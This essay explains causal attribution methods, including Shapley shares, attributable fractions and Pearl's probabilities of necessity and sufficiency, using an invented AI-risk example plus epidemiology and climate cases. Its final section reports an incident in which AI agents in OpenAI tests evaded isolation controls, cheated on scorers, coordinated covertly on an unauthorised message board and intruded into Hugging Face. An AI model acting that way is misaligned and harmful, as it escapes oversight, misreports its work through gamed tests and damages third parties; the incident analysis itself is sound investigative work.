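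The choice of scale doesn't matter when a change helps in some circumstances and does harm in others. VanderWeele and Knol describe a trial of two breast-cancer treatments, one of which included tamoxifen. Patients under 50 with low progesterone receptor levels did better without tamoxifen, and everyone else did better with it. This reversal appears whether outcomes are compared by subtraction or division. Similarly, if obedient AI systems made people safer under accountable governments but less safe under generals planning a coup, the reversal would appear on either scale, and more money for alignment would not remove the problem.

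### High baseline risks

Ratios become unreliable when the baseline risk is high, because a probability can't exceed 100%. Misalignment and racing together multiply the 2% baseline by 5. Someone who thought the risk without either cause was 25% couldn't use the same multipliers, because they would give a probability of 125%. Even at a baseline of 20%, these multipliers would make catastrophe certain. VanderWeele and Knol note that statistical models that multiply risks can also predict probabilities above 100%.

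A common solution is to multiply odds instead. The odds of an event are its probability divided by the probability that it doesn't happen, so a 25% risk has odds of 1 to 3. Multiplying these by 5 gives odds of 5 to 3, or a risk of 62.5%. The result is always a valid probability, but it may still be wrong, because the method assumes that racing would multiply the odds by the same factor in a much more dangerous world. Whether it would depends on how catastrophes happen.

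Differences have a similar limit. In the earlier example with independent risks of 90% from misalignment and 10% from misuse, the interaction contrast is 91 − 90 − 10 + 0 = −9 points. It is negative only because the 9% of futures in which both causes would lead to catastrophe are counted once in the combined risk but twice when the separate risks are added.

Humanity has a 10% chance of avoiding the misalignment catastrophe and a 90% chance of avoiding the misuse catastrophe, so if the two are independent, its chance of avoiding both is 10% × 90% = 9%. With risks of 1% each, the interaction contrast would be only −0.01 points. A pessimist and an optimist could therefore agree that the two dangers are independent and still report very different interactions. VanderWeele and Knol recommend publishing the original risks where possible, along with both measures of interaction. For AI, that means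 giving all four risks for each pair of causes, so that readers with a different baseline can see which numbers they would change.

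## Dividing the total with sequential and Shapley shares

The interaction contrast showed that 30 catastrophes in the running example need both misalignment and racing, but not how many to credit to each. Attributable fractions count all 30 under both causes, which is the main reason they add up to 150%. Getting percentages that add up to the total requires a rule for dividing these joint catastrophes. One rule is to remove the causes one at a time in a fixed order, and another is to average the results over every possible order.

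### Removing the causes in order

A cause's sequential share is the fraction of total risk that we remove by eliminating it after we have already eliminated certain others. Suppose we remove misalignment (M) first, followed by misuse (U), accidents (A) and racing (R). Removing misalignment prevents 60 of the 100 catastrophes. Removing misuse prevents 30 of the 40 that remain, and removing accidents prevents the last 10. Racing gets nothing, because there are no catastrophes left to prevent. Other orders give very different results:

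| Order of removal | M | U | A | R | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| M, U, A, R | 60 | 30 | 10 | 0 | 100 |
| M, R, U, A | 60 | 20 | 0 | 20 | 100 |
| R, M, U, A | 30 | 20 | 0 | 50 | 100 |
| A, U, R, M | 30 | 30 | 10 | 30 | 100 |

Each row adds up to 100 because every catastrophe counts once, at the step that prevents it. But racing's share is 50 if we remove it first and 0 if we remove it last. Someone campaigning for a slowdown and someone campaigning for alignment research could each pick an order that favoured their own campaign without making an arithmetic error.

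Sometimes events have already settled the order. Ferguson and O’Connell (2024), in *Estimating and displaying population attributable fractions using the R package*, give the example of choosing the next risk factor to tackle after a successful campaign against smoking. Likewise, if developers had already solved alignment, racing's sequential share would be the right figure to use, because ending the race could still prevent 20% of the original risk.

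When events don't settle the order of the causes, the analyst has to choose one. The epidemiologists Geir Egil Eide and Olaf Gefeller, who introduced sequential attributable fractions in 1995, recommended starting with the cause that has the largest attributable fraction, according to *Partitioning the population attributable fraction for a sequential chain of effects* (Mason and Tu, 2008). In their example, smoking accounted for 41.2% of chronic cough, and smoking and workplace dust together for 51.2%, which left 10.0% for dust. Smoking's 41.2% included any cases that needed both smoke and dust. In the running example, this rule gives the order M, R, U, A, and racing's 50 shrinks to 20 because misalignment's fraction is slightly larger.

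Mason and Tu prefer to remove causes in the order in which they act. Smoking during pregnancy can lead to low birth weight, which can lead to mild intellectual disability, so they would remove smoking first and give birth weight whatever is left. This makes sense for a chain of causes. But if we put racing first, accidents get 0, even though fixing the faulty early-warning system would prevent 10 catastrophes. There is also no obvious reason to put either misalignment or misuse ahead of the other.

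### Averaging over every order

In 1953, the mathematician Lloyd Shapley solved a similar problem in game theory, the study of how people compete and cooperate. Moretti and Patrone describe it as how to turn information about what every group of players can achieve into an amount for each player. We can use his solution for AI risk by treating the causes as players and the catastrophes we prevent as their winnings.

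A cause's Shapley share is its sequential share averaged over every possible order of elimination. Four causes have 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 = 24 possible orders. Racing's sequential share depends on which causes we have already removed, but not on the order in which we removed them, so there are only eight cases to work out:

| Already removed | Orders | Racing's sequential share |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 6 | 50 |
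| M | 2 | 20 |
| U | 2 | 40 |
| A | 2 | 40 |
| M and U | 2 | 10 |
| M and A | 2 | 10 |
| U and A | 2 | 30 |
| M, U and A | 6 | 0 |

The average is (6 × 50 + 2 × 150 + 6 × 0) / 24 = 600 / 24 = 25.

In general, for n causes, the Shapley share of cause k is:

Σ [s! × (n − s − 1)! / n!] × (sequential share of k after removing S)

The sum covers every set S of causes other than k, including the empty set, and s is the number of causes in S. The exclamation mark means a factorial, so 4! = 4 × 3 × 2 × 1. There are s! ways to order the causes before k and (n − s − 1)! ways to order those after it, so the term in square brackets is the fraction of orders in which exactly the causes in S come before k.

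We can use a shortcut for the running example. When a catastrophe needs two causes, the one we remove first gets the credit. Each comes first in half of the orders, so each gets half. When either cause alone would have been enough, we prevent the catastrophe only by removing both, so the one we remove second gets the credit. Each again gets half.

| Futures | Number | M | U | A | R |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
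| M | 20 | 20 | | | |
| M with R | 30 | 15 | | | 15 |
| U | 10 | | 10 | | |
| U with R | 10 | | 5 | | 5 |
| A with R | 10 | | | 5 | 5 |
| M with U | 10 | 5 | 5 | | |
| M or U, redundantly | 10 | 5 | 5 | | |
| **Shapley share** | **100** | **45** | **25** | **5** | **25** |
| **Attributable fraction** | | **60** | **30** | **10** | **50** |

All four Shapley shares are smaller than the attributable fractions here, but Shapley shares can also be larger. In the earlier example with independent risks of 20% from misalignment and 10% from misuse, removing misalignment prevents 18 percentage points of risk if we do it before removing misuse and 20 if we do it after. The average is 19 of the 28 points, or 67.9%, compared with an attributable fraction of 64.3%. Misuse gets the other 9 points. The Shapley shares are larger because they include the futures in which both catastrophes would occur, which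 neither attributable fraction counts.

The label shares for misalignment and misuse depended on which of two sets of sufficient causes lay behind the 20 ambiguous futures. Shapley shares avoid this problem because we calculate them only from the 16 risks, which are the same for both sets. The Shapley shares are therefore 45 for misalignment and 25 for misuse in either case.

### The rules behind the formula

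The main argument for Shapley's method is that it is the only one that follows four rules:

- The shares add up to the total.
- Two causes that make the same difference in every situation get equal shares.
- A cause that never makes any difference gets nothing.
- If we divide the catastrophes into groups and work out the shares for each group separately, each cause's shares add up to its share of the whole.

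The last rule is what allowed us to work through the table one row at a time.

Sempere lists the same properties in *Shapley values*, a blog post about how to credit people and charities for joint work. The rule about causes that make no difference doesn't follow from the other three, though Sempere suggests it does. Suppose we add a fifth "cause" to the running example, the colour of the developer's logo, and give each of the five causes 20%. This satisfies the other three rules but attributes a fifth of the risk to the logo's colour.

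Three of the rules are hard to object to once we have decided to divide the total. The rule about equal shares needs more defence. Misalignment and racing each get 15 of the 30 futures that need both, because removing either one would prevent all 30. This equal split does not reflect how dangerous each cause is by itself, how easy it is to change or who is to blame for it.

### Heart disease: seven risk factors

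Epidemiologists call the Shapley share the average attributable fraction. Eide and Gefeller proposed it in 1995, and Gefeller and Matthias Land later used the Shapley value explicitly in *A Game‐Theoretic Approach to Partitioning Attributable Risks in Epidemiology*. Ferguson and O'Connell's formula for the average attributable fraction is Shapley's in different notation.

Rückinger, von Kries and Toschke (2009), in *An illustration of and programs estimating attributable fractions in large scale surveys*, compared several methods on data from a US health survey. Their sample had 2,217 people aged 40 or over, of whom 279 reported a diagnosis of coronary heart disease, angina or a heart attack. Seven risk factors have 5,040 possible orders. The table shows the results in percent for one order (from age down to diabetes), for the reverse order, and for the average over all 5,040:

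| Risk factor | Levin's formula | Age first | Diabetes first | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Age 60 or over | 65.2 | 54.0 | 13.3 | 30.9 |
| Male sex | 33.6 | 10.5 | 6.6 | 9.8 |
| High blood pressure | 50.9 | 11.9 | 15.3 | 15.7 |
| High total cholesterol | 33.8 | 5.5 | 12.7 | 10.0 |
| Low HDL cholesterol | 21.8 | 3.2 | 10.6 | 7.1 |
| Smoking | 34.1 | 3.9 | 20.8 | 11.4 |
| Diabetes | 20.4 | 1.3 | 11.0 | 5.4 |
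| **Sum** | **259.8** | **90.3** | **90.3** | **90.3** |

Smoking's share is 3.9% in one order and 20.8% in the other, which moves it from fifth place to first.

Separate attributable fractions can add up to more than 100%, as the 150% in the running example shows. Rückinger and colleagues, however, call 100% the "possible maximum" for the sum and prefer average fractions partly because they stay below it. Levin's formula is biased in their study because it ignores confounding, but when they corrected for this with a better method, the seven separate fractions still added up to about 203%. Most of the excess over 100% therefore seems to come from overlap, which isn't an error.

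They also write that their results leave only about 10% of cases for heredity and all other environmental factors. This subtraction repeats the mistake made in the dispute over cancer and work, because heredity could also have been necessary for many of the other 90% of cases.

The shares also depend on which risk factors are included. When Rückinger and colleagues left out high blood pressure, the share for age rose from 30.9% to 37.4%, and the sum of the shares fell only to 86.6%.

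### Stroke: when causes affect one another

Rückinger and colleagues removed a risk factor by changing its value for everyone in a statistical model and leaving all other values unchanged. This is a problem if one risk factor affects another. For example, people who exercise more tend to have lower blood pressure. If everyone became active, there would be fewer strokes and fewer people with high blood pressure. Removing high blood pressure afterwards would prevent fewer strokes, both because exercise had already prevented some and because fewer people would have high blood pressure. The usual calculation includes only the first reason.

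Ferguson, O'Connell and O'Donnell (2020), in *Revisiting sequential attributable fractions*, solve this with a causal network, which combines a diagram of arrows from causes to effects with a probability model for each variable given its direct causes. To remove inactivity, they make everybody in a simulated population active and recalculate every variable further along the arrows, including blood pressure and stroke.

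Ferguson and colleagues applied the method to ten risk factors in INTERSTROKE, a study of stroke patients and matched controls in 32 countries. Ten factors can be ordered in more than 3.6 million ways, so they averaged over 10,000 random orders. Removing all ten would prevent an estimated 88.6% of strokes, whether or not the calculation includes indirect effects. But including them raised the share for physical inactivity from 16.5% to 19.5% and lowered the share for high blood pressure from 23.8% to 23.0%. The differences were larger for some of the sequential shares. The researchers suggest that errors in different directions partly cancel in the average.

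The method depends on having the right causal network, which the data can't fully confirm. In the stroke study, heavy drinking was associated with fewer heart problems such as irregular heartbeat. Drinking might have had this effect, or people might have drunk less after a doctor diagnosed the problem, in which case the network's arrow from drinking to heart problems points the wrong way. The researchers also acknowledge that "removing" a bad diet is vague in the same way as removing obesity.

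The same problem can arise with AI if racing produces the misalignment in the 30 "M with R" futures. Ending the race would still prevent all 30 catastrophes, so the correct Shapley shares are still 45 for misalignment and 25 for racing. But an analyst who removed racing and left each system as misaligned as before would conclude that ending the race prevents none of them. The analyst would then assign all 30 to misalignment, making its share 60 and racing's 10. All the shares would still add up to 100, so checking the sum would not reveal the error.

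When there are only a few causes, we don't need to sample orders. Ferguson and O'Connell point out that every sequential share is the difference between two joint fractions, where a joint fraction is the share of risk we remove by eliminating a whole group of causes. Ten causes have 1,023 such groups, but four have only 15, so the 16 risks from the running example are enough to calculate every Shapley share.

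### Splitting racing into two conditions

The Shapley shares can also change when we describe the same causes in more detail. We could split racing into two conditions, having a rival close behind and having a lot to lose by coming second. Suppose both were necessary for every catastrophe that required racing, because a developer without a close rival would have no reason to hurry, and neither would one with little to lose by finishing second.

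Each "M with R" catastrophe now has three necessary conditions instead of two, so misalignment gets a third of the 30 instead of half:

| Cause | Racing as one cause | Racing as two conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Misalignment | 45 | 40 |
| Misuse | 25 | 23.3 |
| Accident | 5 | 3.3 |
| Racing | 25 | 16.7 + 16.7 = 33.3 |

The same 100 catastrophes happen, and ending the race would still prevent 50 of them. But racing's combined share has risen from 25 to 33.3, and misalignment's has fallen from 45 to 40. With three necessary conditions, racing and misalignment would tie at 37.5 each, and with four, racing would have the largest share.

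Sempere shows a similar effect in an invented example, in which a charity reminds people in an Indian state to get vaccinated. The reminders lead to 500,000 more vaccinations, which require both the charity and the government. If the government counts as one participant, the charity gets half the credit, or 250,000 vaccinations. If it counts as ten separate agencies, all of them necessary, the charity gets one eleventh, or about 45,000. The charity's cost per credited vaccination rises from $0.40 to $2.20 for the same work.

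Attributable fractions are more stable in this respect. Each of the two racing conditions has a fraction of 50%, because removing either would end the race. Misalignment's fraction stays at 60%. Adding the two racing fractions to get 100% would be a mistake, because removing both conditions would still prevent only 50% of the risk.

An analyst could avoid the splitting problem by dividing the total among the main categories first, then dividing racing's 25 between its two conditions. But someone has to choose the main categories, and published schemes differ on whether racing is one of them. The Shapley method can't settle this, because the calculation starts with a list of causes.

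### Why half each?

Other rules for dividing the 30 "M with R" catastrophes also give shares that add up to the total. We could divide them in proportion to the number of catastrophes each cause can produce without the other. Racing never produces a catastrophe by itself in the running example, so misalignment would get all 30. Or we could use the attributable fractions, 60 and 50, as weights. Misalignment would then get 30 × 60/110 = 16.4, and racing 13.6.

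Equal division is a convention. Under all three rules, the same futures end in catastrophe and removing either cause has the same effect, so observing the 1,000 futures could not show that 15 and 15 is right and 16.4 and 13.6 is wrong. According to *Shapley values an introductory example*, a forum post that recommends the method, there is no mathematically "correct" way to assign credit. Columbia Public Health's *Adjusted Attributable Fractions*, a guide for researchers, notes that no statistical test can choose between sequential and average fractions.

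The shares still depend on what would happen if we removed each combination of causes, so they aren't arbitrary. The facts behind misalignment's 45 are invented for this example, but two analysts who accept them, the four rules and the same list of causes will get the same number. However, "racing is responsible for 25% of the risk" sounds like a finding about racing alone, when the figure also depends on the sharing rule and the list of causes.

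### Can Shapley values tell a funder what to fund?

Sempere argues that donors should use Shapley values instead of counterfactual impact, which is the difference between what happens with a person's contribution and what happens without it. Like attributable fractions, counterfactual impacts may not add up to the total. For example, Isaac Newton and Gottfried Leibniz each invented calculus at about the same time. If either had never lived, we would still have had calculus, so the counterfactual impact of each is zero. The Shapley value gives each of them half the credit.

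In one of Sempere's examples, ten people copy GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, and release it publicly, and the first release does all the damage. No individual makes a counterfactual difference, because the other nine would have released it anyway. The Shapley value gives each person a tenth of the blame. This seems much better than blaming nobody, though stopping one of the ten would still prevent none of the damage.

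Sempere also argues that people who maximise their own counterfactual impact can make worse decisions as a group. Alice and Bob each have $1,000 to give away. They can jointly fund a $2,000 project that does 15 units of good, or each fund a separate $1,000 project that does 10. Each has a counterfactual impact of 15 if they fund the joint project, because it needs both donors, but only 10 if they fund separate projects. If both maximise their counterfactual impact, they will choose the joint project and do 15 units of good when they could have done 20. Their Shapley values are 7.5 each for the joint project and 10 each for the separate ones, so maximising Shapley value would lead them to choose the separate projects.

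But suppose Bob has already given his $1,000 to the joint project and can't get it back. Alice can do 15 units of good by completing the project, or 10 by funding her own. Her Shapley values for these options are still 7.5 and 10, so if she followed them, she would fund her own project and do 5 fewer units of good. The Shapley value led to a better choice in the original case only because both donors could still change their minds. Even then, they could have found the best choice by comparing the totals, 15 and 20, without dividing the credit.

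In the running example, misuse and racing both have a Shapley share of 25. A funder who could remove either one for the same price should remove racing, because that would prevent 50 catastrophes, while removing misuse would prevent 30. If alignment had already been solved, the funder should remove misuse instead, because that would still prevent 30, while removing racing would prevent only 20. The equal shares don't show either difference, so the funder needs to know what each option would prevent given what other people have done or are likely to do.

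Shapley values seem more useful after the fact, when several people have contributed to a result and want to divide a prize, a bill or the blame. Even then, they have to agree on who counts as one participant.

### Krieger's objection to percentages that sum to 100%

The epidemiologist Nancy Krieger rejects treating causes as shares that add up to 100%. In *Health Equity and the Fallacy of Treating Causes of Population Health* (2017), she argues that this misrepresents how causes work and can mislead governments about where to spend money.

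One of her examples is Richard Doll and Richard Peto's 1981 report on cancer in the United States. They knew that causes of cancer could interact, and wrote that it would be wrong to present "a neat balance sheet adding up to 100%". But they decided to ignore the problem, and the best estimates in their table, such as 30% for tobacco and 35% for diet, added up to 97%. Many readers took these percentages to be separate portions of one total. When Peto published almost the same figures in 1985, he added a line giving the total as "200 or more", because a cancer can have two or more causes.

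Another example is County Health Rankings, a website that compares the health of US counties and assigns 40% of health to social and economic factors, 30% to behaviour, 20% to clinical care and 10% to the physical environment. The project based these weights on expert opinion, earlier research and its own analysis of how much each factor explained differences between counties. Krieger objects that explaining differences isn't the same as explaining causes. A study meant to check the weights found that the four factors together explained an average of 54% of the variation between counties within a state, from 2.7% in Arizona to 87.2% in Wyoming. The effects of poverty or pollution on health presumably don't differ that much between the two states.

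Frakt, Jha and Glied (2020) similarly conclude that figures dividing health into factors that add up to 100% "fail to be useful for policy guidance".

Separate attributable fractions add up to more than 100% when the outcome requires all the causes, as in phenylketonuria, but the fractions for the independent risks of 20% and 10% added up to only 93%. Krieger therefore overstates the point when she writes that the sum must exceed 100% if different causes produce an outcome.

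Defenders of average fractions can answer much of the rest. Ferguson and O'Connell accept that the separate fractions won't normally add up to the joint one. They first calculate the joint fraction, by estimating what would happen if all the causes disappeared, and then divide it. The joint fraction doesn't have to be 100%, and in the heart disease and stroke studies it was about 90%. They call average fractions the "most convincing" of the methods proposed for dividing it. Rückinger and colleagues add that unadjusted fractions can greatly exaggerate how much disease a prevention programme could prevent, and recommend publishing average fractions at least as a supplement.

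These replies answer the charge that average fractions rest on a simple mistake. County Health Rankings chose weights that added up to 100%, whereas an average fraction is calculated from estimated effects by a defined method. But the replies don't show why a health official would need to divide the total. If smoking's separate fraction is too high because of confounding, the solution is to correct for confounding. Averaging also lowers the figure for a different reason, by giving part of the credit for preventable cases to age, sex and the other factors. An official who wanted to know how much heart disease would disappear if nobody smoked would need the corrected fraction of about 27%, not the average of 11.4%.

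Krieger's alternative is to estimate what a particular change would do, and for whom, without dividing the total. She cites a study estimating that raising New York City's minimum wage to $15 an hour could have prevented 2,800 to 5,500 premature deaths, mostly in poorer neighbourhoods. Other researchers could make similar estimates for cleaner air or better clinics, and the figures could overlap without anyone having to credit just one policy with preventing a death that either would have prevented.

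## Judging necessity and sufficiency

Krieger's alternative estimates what a policy would do. After a disaster, an investigator asks instead whether it would have happened without a particular cause. Attributable fractions and Shapley shares don't answer this, because they describe all the possible catastrophes together. In 1999, Pearl defined one probability to answer the investigator's question and another to measure how likely a cause would be to do harm where it is now absent.

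### Pearl's three probabilities

The probability of necessity applies when a cause was present and the catastrophe happened. It is the probability that the catastrophe would not have happened without the cause.

The probability of sufficiency is the probability that adding the cause would have produced a catastrophe, given that the cause was absent and no catastrophe happened.

To calculate the first for the running example, we need to know where each cause is present, as well as where it was needed. Suppose misalignment, misuse and accidents are present only in the catastrophes whose rows list them, while companies are racing in all 50 catastrophes that needed a race and in 40 of the 50 that didn't.

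| Cause | Catastrophes where present | Catastrophes where necessary | Probability of necessity | Attributable fraction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misalignment | 70 | 60 | 86% | 60% |
| Misuse | 40 | 30 | 75% | 30% |
| Accident | 10 | 10 | 100% | 10% |
| Racing | 90 | 50 | 56% | 50% |

Accidents have the highest probability of necessity and the lowest attributable fraction, because they are decisive whenever they occur but they rarely occur. Racing is present in nearly every catastrophe but made the difference in only about half of them. The last two columns are related by a simple formula:

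attributable fraction = probability of necessity × share of catastrophes in which the cause was present

For misalignment, this is 60/70 × 70/100 = 60%. Miettinen's formula is the same, except that it uses (RR − 1)/RR instead of the probability of necessity.

The 56% for racing is an average over 90 catastrophes, and an investigator who knows more about the case should use a different number. If the disaster was an accident, for example, the probability that racing was necessary is 100%, because none of the 10 accidents in the table would have happened without racing.

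To judge sufficiency, we need facts about the 900 safe futures that aren't in the table. Suppose that misalignment is absent from 800 of them and that adding it would cause a catastrophe in 200 of those. Its probability of sufficiency is then 200/800 = 25%. Suppose also that racing is absent from 300 safe futures and that adding it would cause a catastrophe in 15 of those, which gives 15/300 = 5%. (These figures replace the 500 misaligned futures we assumed when testing Levin's formula.) Racing's probability is low because racing does harm only when there is a misaligned system, a malicious person or an accident for it to make worse.

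Pearl's third measure, the probability of necessity and sufficiency, covers all 1,000 futures. It is the probability that a catastrophe would happen with the cause and would not happen without it, so it is the share of futures that belong to Suzuki's "causal" type. Tian and Pearl (2000), in *Probabilities of Causation*, give a formula that connects it to the other two. For misalignment, 7% of futures contain both misalignment and a catastrophe, and 80% contain neither:

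7% × 86% + 80% × 25% = 6% + 20% = 26%

For racing, the same calculation gives 5% + 1.5% = 6.5%.

The 25% depends on how badly misaligned the added systems are, so "adding misalignment" needs as careful a description as "if alignment were solved".

### What the data can tell us

In the running example, we know which causes each catastrophe needed, but in practice nobody can rerun a disaster without one of its causes. Tian and Pearl worked out how much we can learn about necessity and sufficiency from two kinds of evidence. Experimental data show how often the outcome happens when somebody imposes or removes the cause, and observational data show how often the cause and the outcome occur together when nobody interferes.

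With both kinds of data, and no assumptions about how the cause works, the probability of necessity is at least:

(total risk − risk with the cause removed) / probability that the cause is present and the outcome happens

For misalignment, this is (10% − 4%) / 7% = 86%. The upper limit is:

(probability of safety with the cause removed − probability that the cause is absent and the outcome doesn't happen) / probability that the cause is present and the outcome happens

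This gives (96% − 80%) / 7%, which is more than 100%, so the data don't rule out that misalignment was necessary every time it was present.

The 86% is a minimum because misalignment might prevent some catastrophes as well as cause them. Suppose removing it prevented 65 catastrophes and caused 5 new ones. The risk would still fall from 10% to 4%, but misalignment would have been necessary in 65 of 70 cases, or 93%. If the cause never prevents the outcome, a condition Tian and Pearl call monotonicity, the minimum is exact.

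The lower limit is also a check on expert judgement. An expert who accepts the 10%, 4% and 7% estimates can't also say that misalignment was probably unnecessary in the catastrophes where it was present.

Suppose there is no confounding, so the groups with and without the cause would otherwise have had the same risk. The probability of necessity is then at least 1 − 1/RR, where RR is the relative risk. For example, if the risk of catastrophe is 30% with misalignment and 5% without it, the relative risk is 6, and the probability of necessity is at least 1 − 1/6, or about 83%.

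We can see why by imagining 100 futures, of which 30 end in catastrophe with misalignment and 5 without it. If misalignment never prevents a catastrophe, those 5 are among the 30, so misalignment is necessary for the other 25, or 83% of the 30. At the other extreme, misalignment prevents the catastrophe in all 5, so none of them are among the 30, and misalignment is necessary for all 30, or 100%.

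The same 100 futures give the probability of sufficiency. Without misalignment, 95 are safe. Adding misalignment would cause a catastrophe in 25 of those 95 (26%) under monotonicity, and in at most 30 (32%) without that assumption. So misalignment could be necessary for at least five in six of the catastrophes where it is present, even though adding it to the safe futures would leave most of them safe.

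Confounding can bias the simple formula. In the running example, 70 of the 170 misaligned futures end in catastrophe (41%), as do 30 of the 830 aligned ones (3.6%). With those risks, the formula gives 91%, not 86%. It assumes that without misalignment the 170 futures would have had the same 3.6% risk as the aligned ones. In fact, 10 of the 170 (5.9%) would still have ended in catastrophe, because terrorists were about to strike anyway.

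Epidemiologists often call a simple ratio based on two observed risks the "attributable fraction" among exposed people. In *Probabilities of Causation*, Tian and Pearl object that such a ratio doesn't attribute anything until somebody defends the causal assumptions, which published figures usually fail to do. Later researchers have tried to learn more from the same data. *Bounding Probabilities of Causation with Partial Causal Diagrams* (2026) narrows the bounds on these probabilities by using whatever is known about the causal structure, even if the full diagram is unknown.

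### A lawsuit over a drug

Courts deciding whether a product "more probably than not" caused an injury have often required a relative risk above 2. With no confounding, that guarantees a probability of necessity above 50%. Tian and Pearl call the rule conservative, because the true probability can be higher than the minimum implied by the relative risk.

An invented case shows how misleading one kind of evidence can be. Mr A took a painkiller and died, and his family sues the manufacturer. In an experiment, 16 of every 1,000 patients given the drug died, compared with 14 of every 1,000 not given it. The manufacturer argues that the drug makes hardly any difference, and the simple formula supports this argument, giving (16 − 14)/16 = 12.5%.

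The family has observational data on patients who chose for themselves. Of 1,000 who took the drug, 2 died, and of 1,000 who didn't, 28 died. We know from the experiment that if none of these 2,000 patients had taken the drug, 14 in 1,000 would have died, which is 28 people. The 28 who died without the drug already account for all of them. Both patients who took the drug and died would therefore have survived without it, so the probability of necessity is 100%, even though the observational data alone make the drug look protective.

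This is because terminally ill patients happened to avoid the drug, so anyone who took it and died was killed by it. Tian and Pearl admit they contrived the numbers, but an investigator of an AI disaster could make the manufacturer's mistake by applying an average effect, such as how much racing raises the risk across all companies, to the one company that had the disaster.

Sufficiency has the same difficulty. Mr B has avoided the drug and survived, and wonders whether to start taking it. The death rate was 0.2% among people who chose the drug and 1.6% among those given it in the experiment. Neither figure measures his risk, because nobody studied people who, like him, went without the drug and lived. The data put his risk somewhere between 0.2% and 3.1%. If the drug never prevents a death, his risk is 0.2%. Similarly, a careful AI company that has so far avoided disaster can't infer how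 dangerous it would be to join a race from the record of companies that chose to race.

### Excess cases and etiologic cases

The 10 redundant futures cause a different problem. Suppose the misaligned system releases its pathogen before the terrorists release theirs, and kills millions of people. Most of us would say that misalignment caused the catastrophe, even though a catastrophe would have happened without it.

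In 1988, the epidemiologists Sander Greenland and James Robins distinguished etiologic cases from excess cases. In an etiologic case, the exposure helped cause the disease. An excess case would not have occurred by the end of the study without the exposure. As Gatto and Campbell explain, every excess case is also an etiologic case, but an etiologic case isn't an excess case if something else would have caused the disease before the study ended.

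In the running example, misalignment's excess fraction is 60%, the same as its attributable fraction. Its etiologic fraction is between 60% and 70%, depending on how often the misaligned system strikes first in the redundant futures. If it strikes first in 7 of the 10, misalignment's etiologic fraction is 67% and misuse's is 33%. We can't determine from the 16 risks whether 7 is right, because they measure only whether a catastrophe happens, not which cause strikes first.

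Etiologic fractions overlap too, and here they add up to 160% if only one cause acts in each redundant future. They count the causes that produced each catastrophe, so they include the 10 futures that attributable fractions leave out, but they still double-count the 60 catastrophes that needed two causes.

Timing makes the gap between the two fractions larger. Vineis and Kriebel give the example of a workplace substance that causes asthma. Some workers who would have developed asthma anyway may get it earlier because of the substance. They are etiologic cases, and it seems right to count them as harmed, but the usual formulas miss them and so, according to Vineis and Kriebel, generally underestimate the etiologic fraction by an unknown amount.

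This matters in court because, as Höfler notes, courts count something as a cause if it made an injury happen sooner, as well as if the injury would not otherwise have happened at all. Suppose 100 exposed workers have asthma by the age of 60, and 60 of them would have had it by then without the exposure. The relative risk is 100/60, or about 1.7, so a court that required a relative risk of 2 would reject every claim. The exposure was necessary for 40 of the workers to have asthma by 60. But it may also have brought the disease forward by years in some or all of the other 60, so the probability that it harmed a given worker could be anywhere from 40% to 100%. A court therefore can't conclude from a relative risk below 2 that an exposure probably didn't cause a worker's disease, even though a relative risk above 2 can show that it probably did.

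For AI, the period ends at the date used to define total risk. A redundant future therefore isn't an excess case for misalignment if the terrorists would have struck a year later but still before that date. Anyone who cares about the extra year would need to count years lost as well as catastrophes.

### Heatwaves

Climate scientists face the investigator's question whenever a heatwave or flood makes the news. *Causal counterfactual theory for the attribution of weather and climate-related events* (Hannart, Pearl and colleagues, 2015) applied Pearl's probabilities of necessity and sufficiency to climate science. Scientists cannot observe an Earth without greenhouse gas emissions, so Hannart and colleagues use computer experiments to estimate the probability of an event in the world as it is and in a world without human influence.

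Climate scientists already used the fraction of attributable risk, which is 1 minus the ratio of an event's probability without emissions to its probability with them. It equals the probability of necessity when there is no confounding and the cause never prevents the outcome. Confounding isn't a concern in a computer experiment because the researchers decide which simulated worlds have the emissions.

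Adding the probability of sufficiency shows what that fraction leaves out. Here is an invented heatwave that has a 0.1% chance of happening in any one year without emissions and a 1% chance with them:

| Event | Risk without emissions | Risk with emissions | Necessity | Sufficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The heatwave in one particular year | 0.1% | 1% | 90% | 0.9% |
| At least one such heatwave in 200 years | 18% | 87% | 79% | 84% |

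The second row assumes that each year is independent of the others. If the heatwave happens this summer, the emissions were very probably necessary for it. But they were far from sufficient to cause it this summer, because it also required the right weather. Over 200 years, the right weather is so likely to occur at least once that the emissions become close to sufficient. Their necessity falls, because a heatwave at some point also becomes more likely without them.

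So "emissions caused the heatwave" can be a strong claim or a weak one, depending on which probability the speaker means and how they define the event. The same goes for AI, where racing might be far from sufficient for a catastrophe in 2035 but much closer to sufficient for one sometime this century.

The 90% figure also assumes monotonicity, meaning that emissions never prevent a heatwave that would otherwise have happened. This is doubtful for weather, because decades of emissions change the exact sequence of hot and cool summers, and so may prevent a heatwave in one year while causing several in others. In that case, the true figure is at least 90%.

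### The Hugging Face intrusion

There has been no AI catastrophe to investigate, but at least one serious failure has detailed public reports. In July 2026, during internal cybersecurity tests at OpenAI, AI agents got around the controls meant to isolate them and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) says that the agents obtained limited private data from Hugging Face and that the events did not affect OpenAI's customer data.

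OpenAI names several contributing conditions. The agents tended to cheat on tests and rarely gave up on tasks they couldn't solve. They communicated when they were meant to work alone, and adopted one another's goals. OpenAI had not applied its usual safeguards to the tests, the agents found unknown flaws in the isolation, and staff did not respond strongly enough to early warning signs.

Saying that a condition "contributed" could mean that it was necessary, that it played a part, or only that it was present. The reports give much stronger evidence of necessity for some conditions than for others.

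There is good evidence that the unsolvable tasks mattered. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by two staff members of the AI evaluation organisation METR and one from Redwood Research, describes how agents with impossible tasks looked for ways to cheat the automated scorer. The attack on Hugging Face grew out of that effort. OpenAI reports that its models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks before the incident, and that 93% of the tasks the agents discussed on their unauthorised message board came from those 198.

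A task from the unsolved set was therefore about 47 times as likely to be discussed as any other. Tian and Pearl's simple formula would turn this into a probability of necessity of at least 98%, but that figure would apply to a task being discussed, not to the intrusion. The formula also assumes that the tasks didn't affect one another, but agents on a message board clearly influence each other's work. The agents' own reasoning is better evidence. Many believed that their tasks were impossible, and they attacked Hugging Face mainly to find out how the scorer worked. If all the tasks had been solvable, this attack would probably not have happened, although agents that had learned to cheat in training might have caused some other incident.

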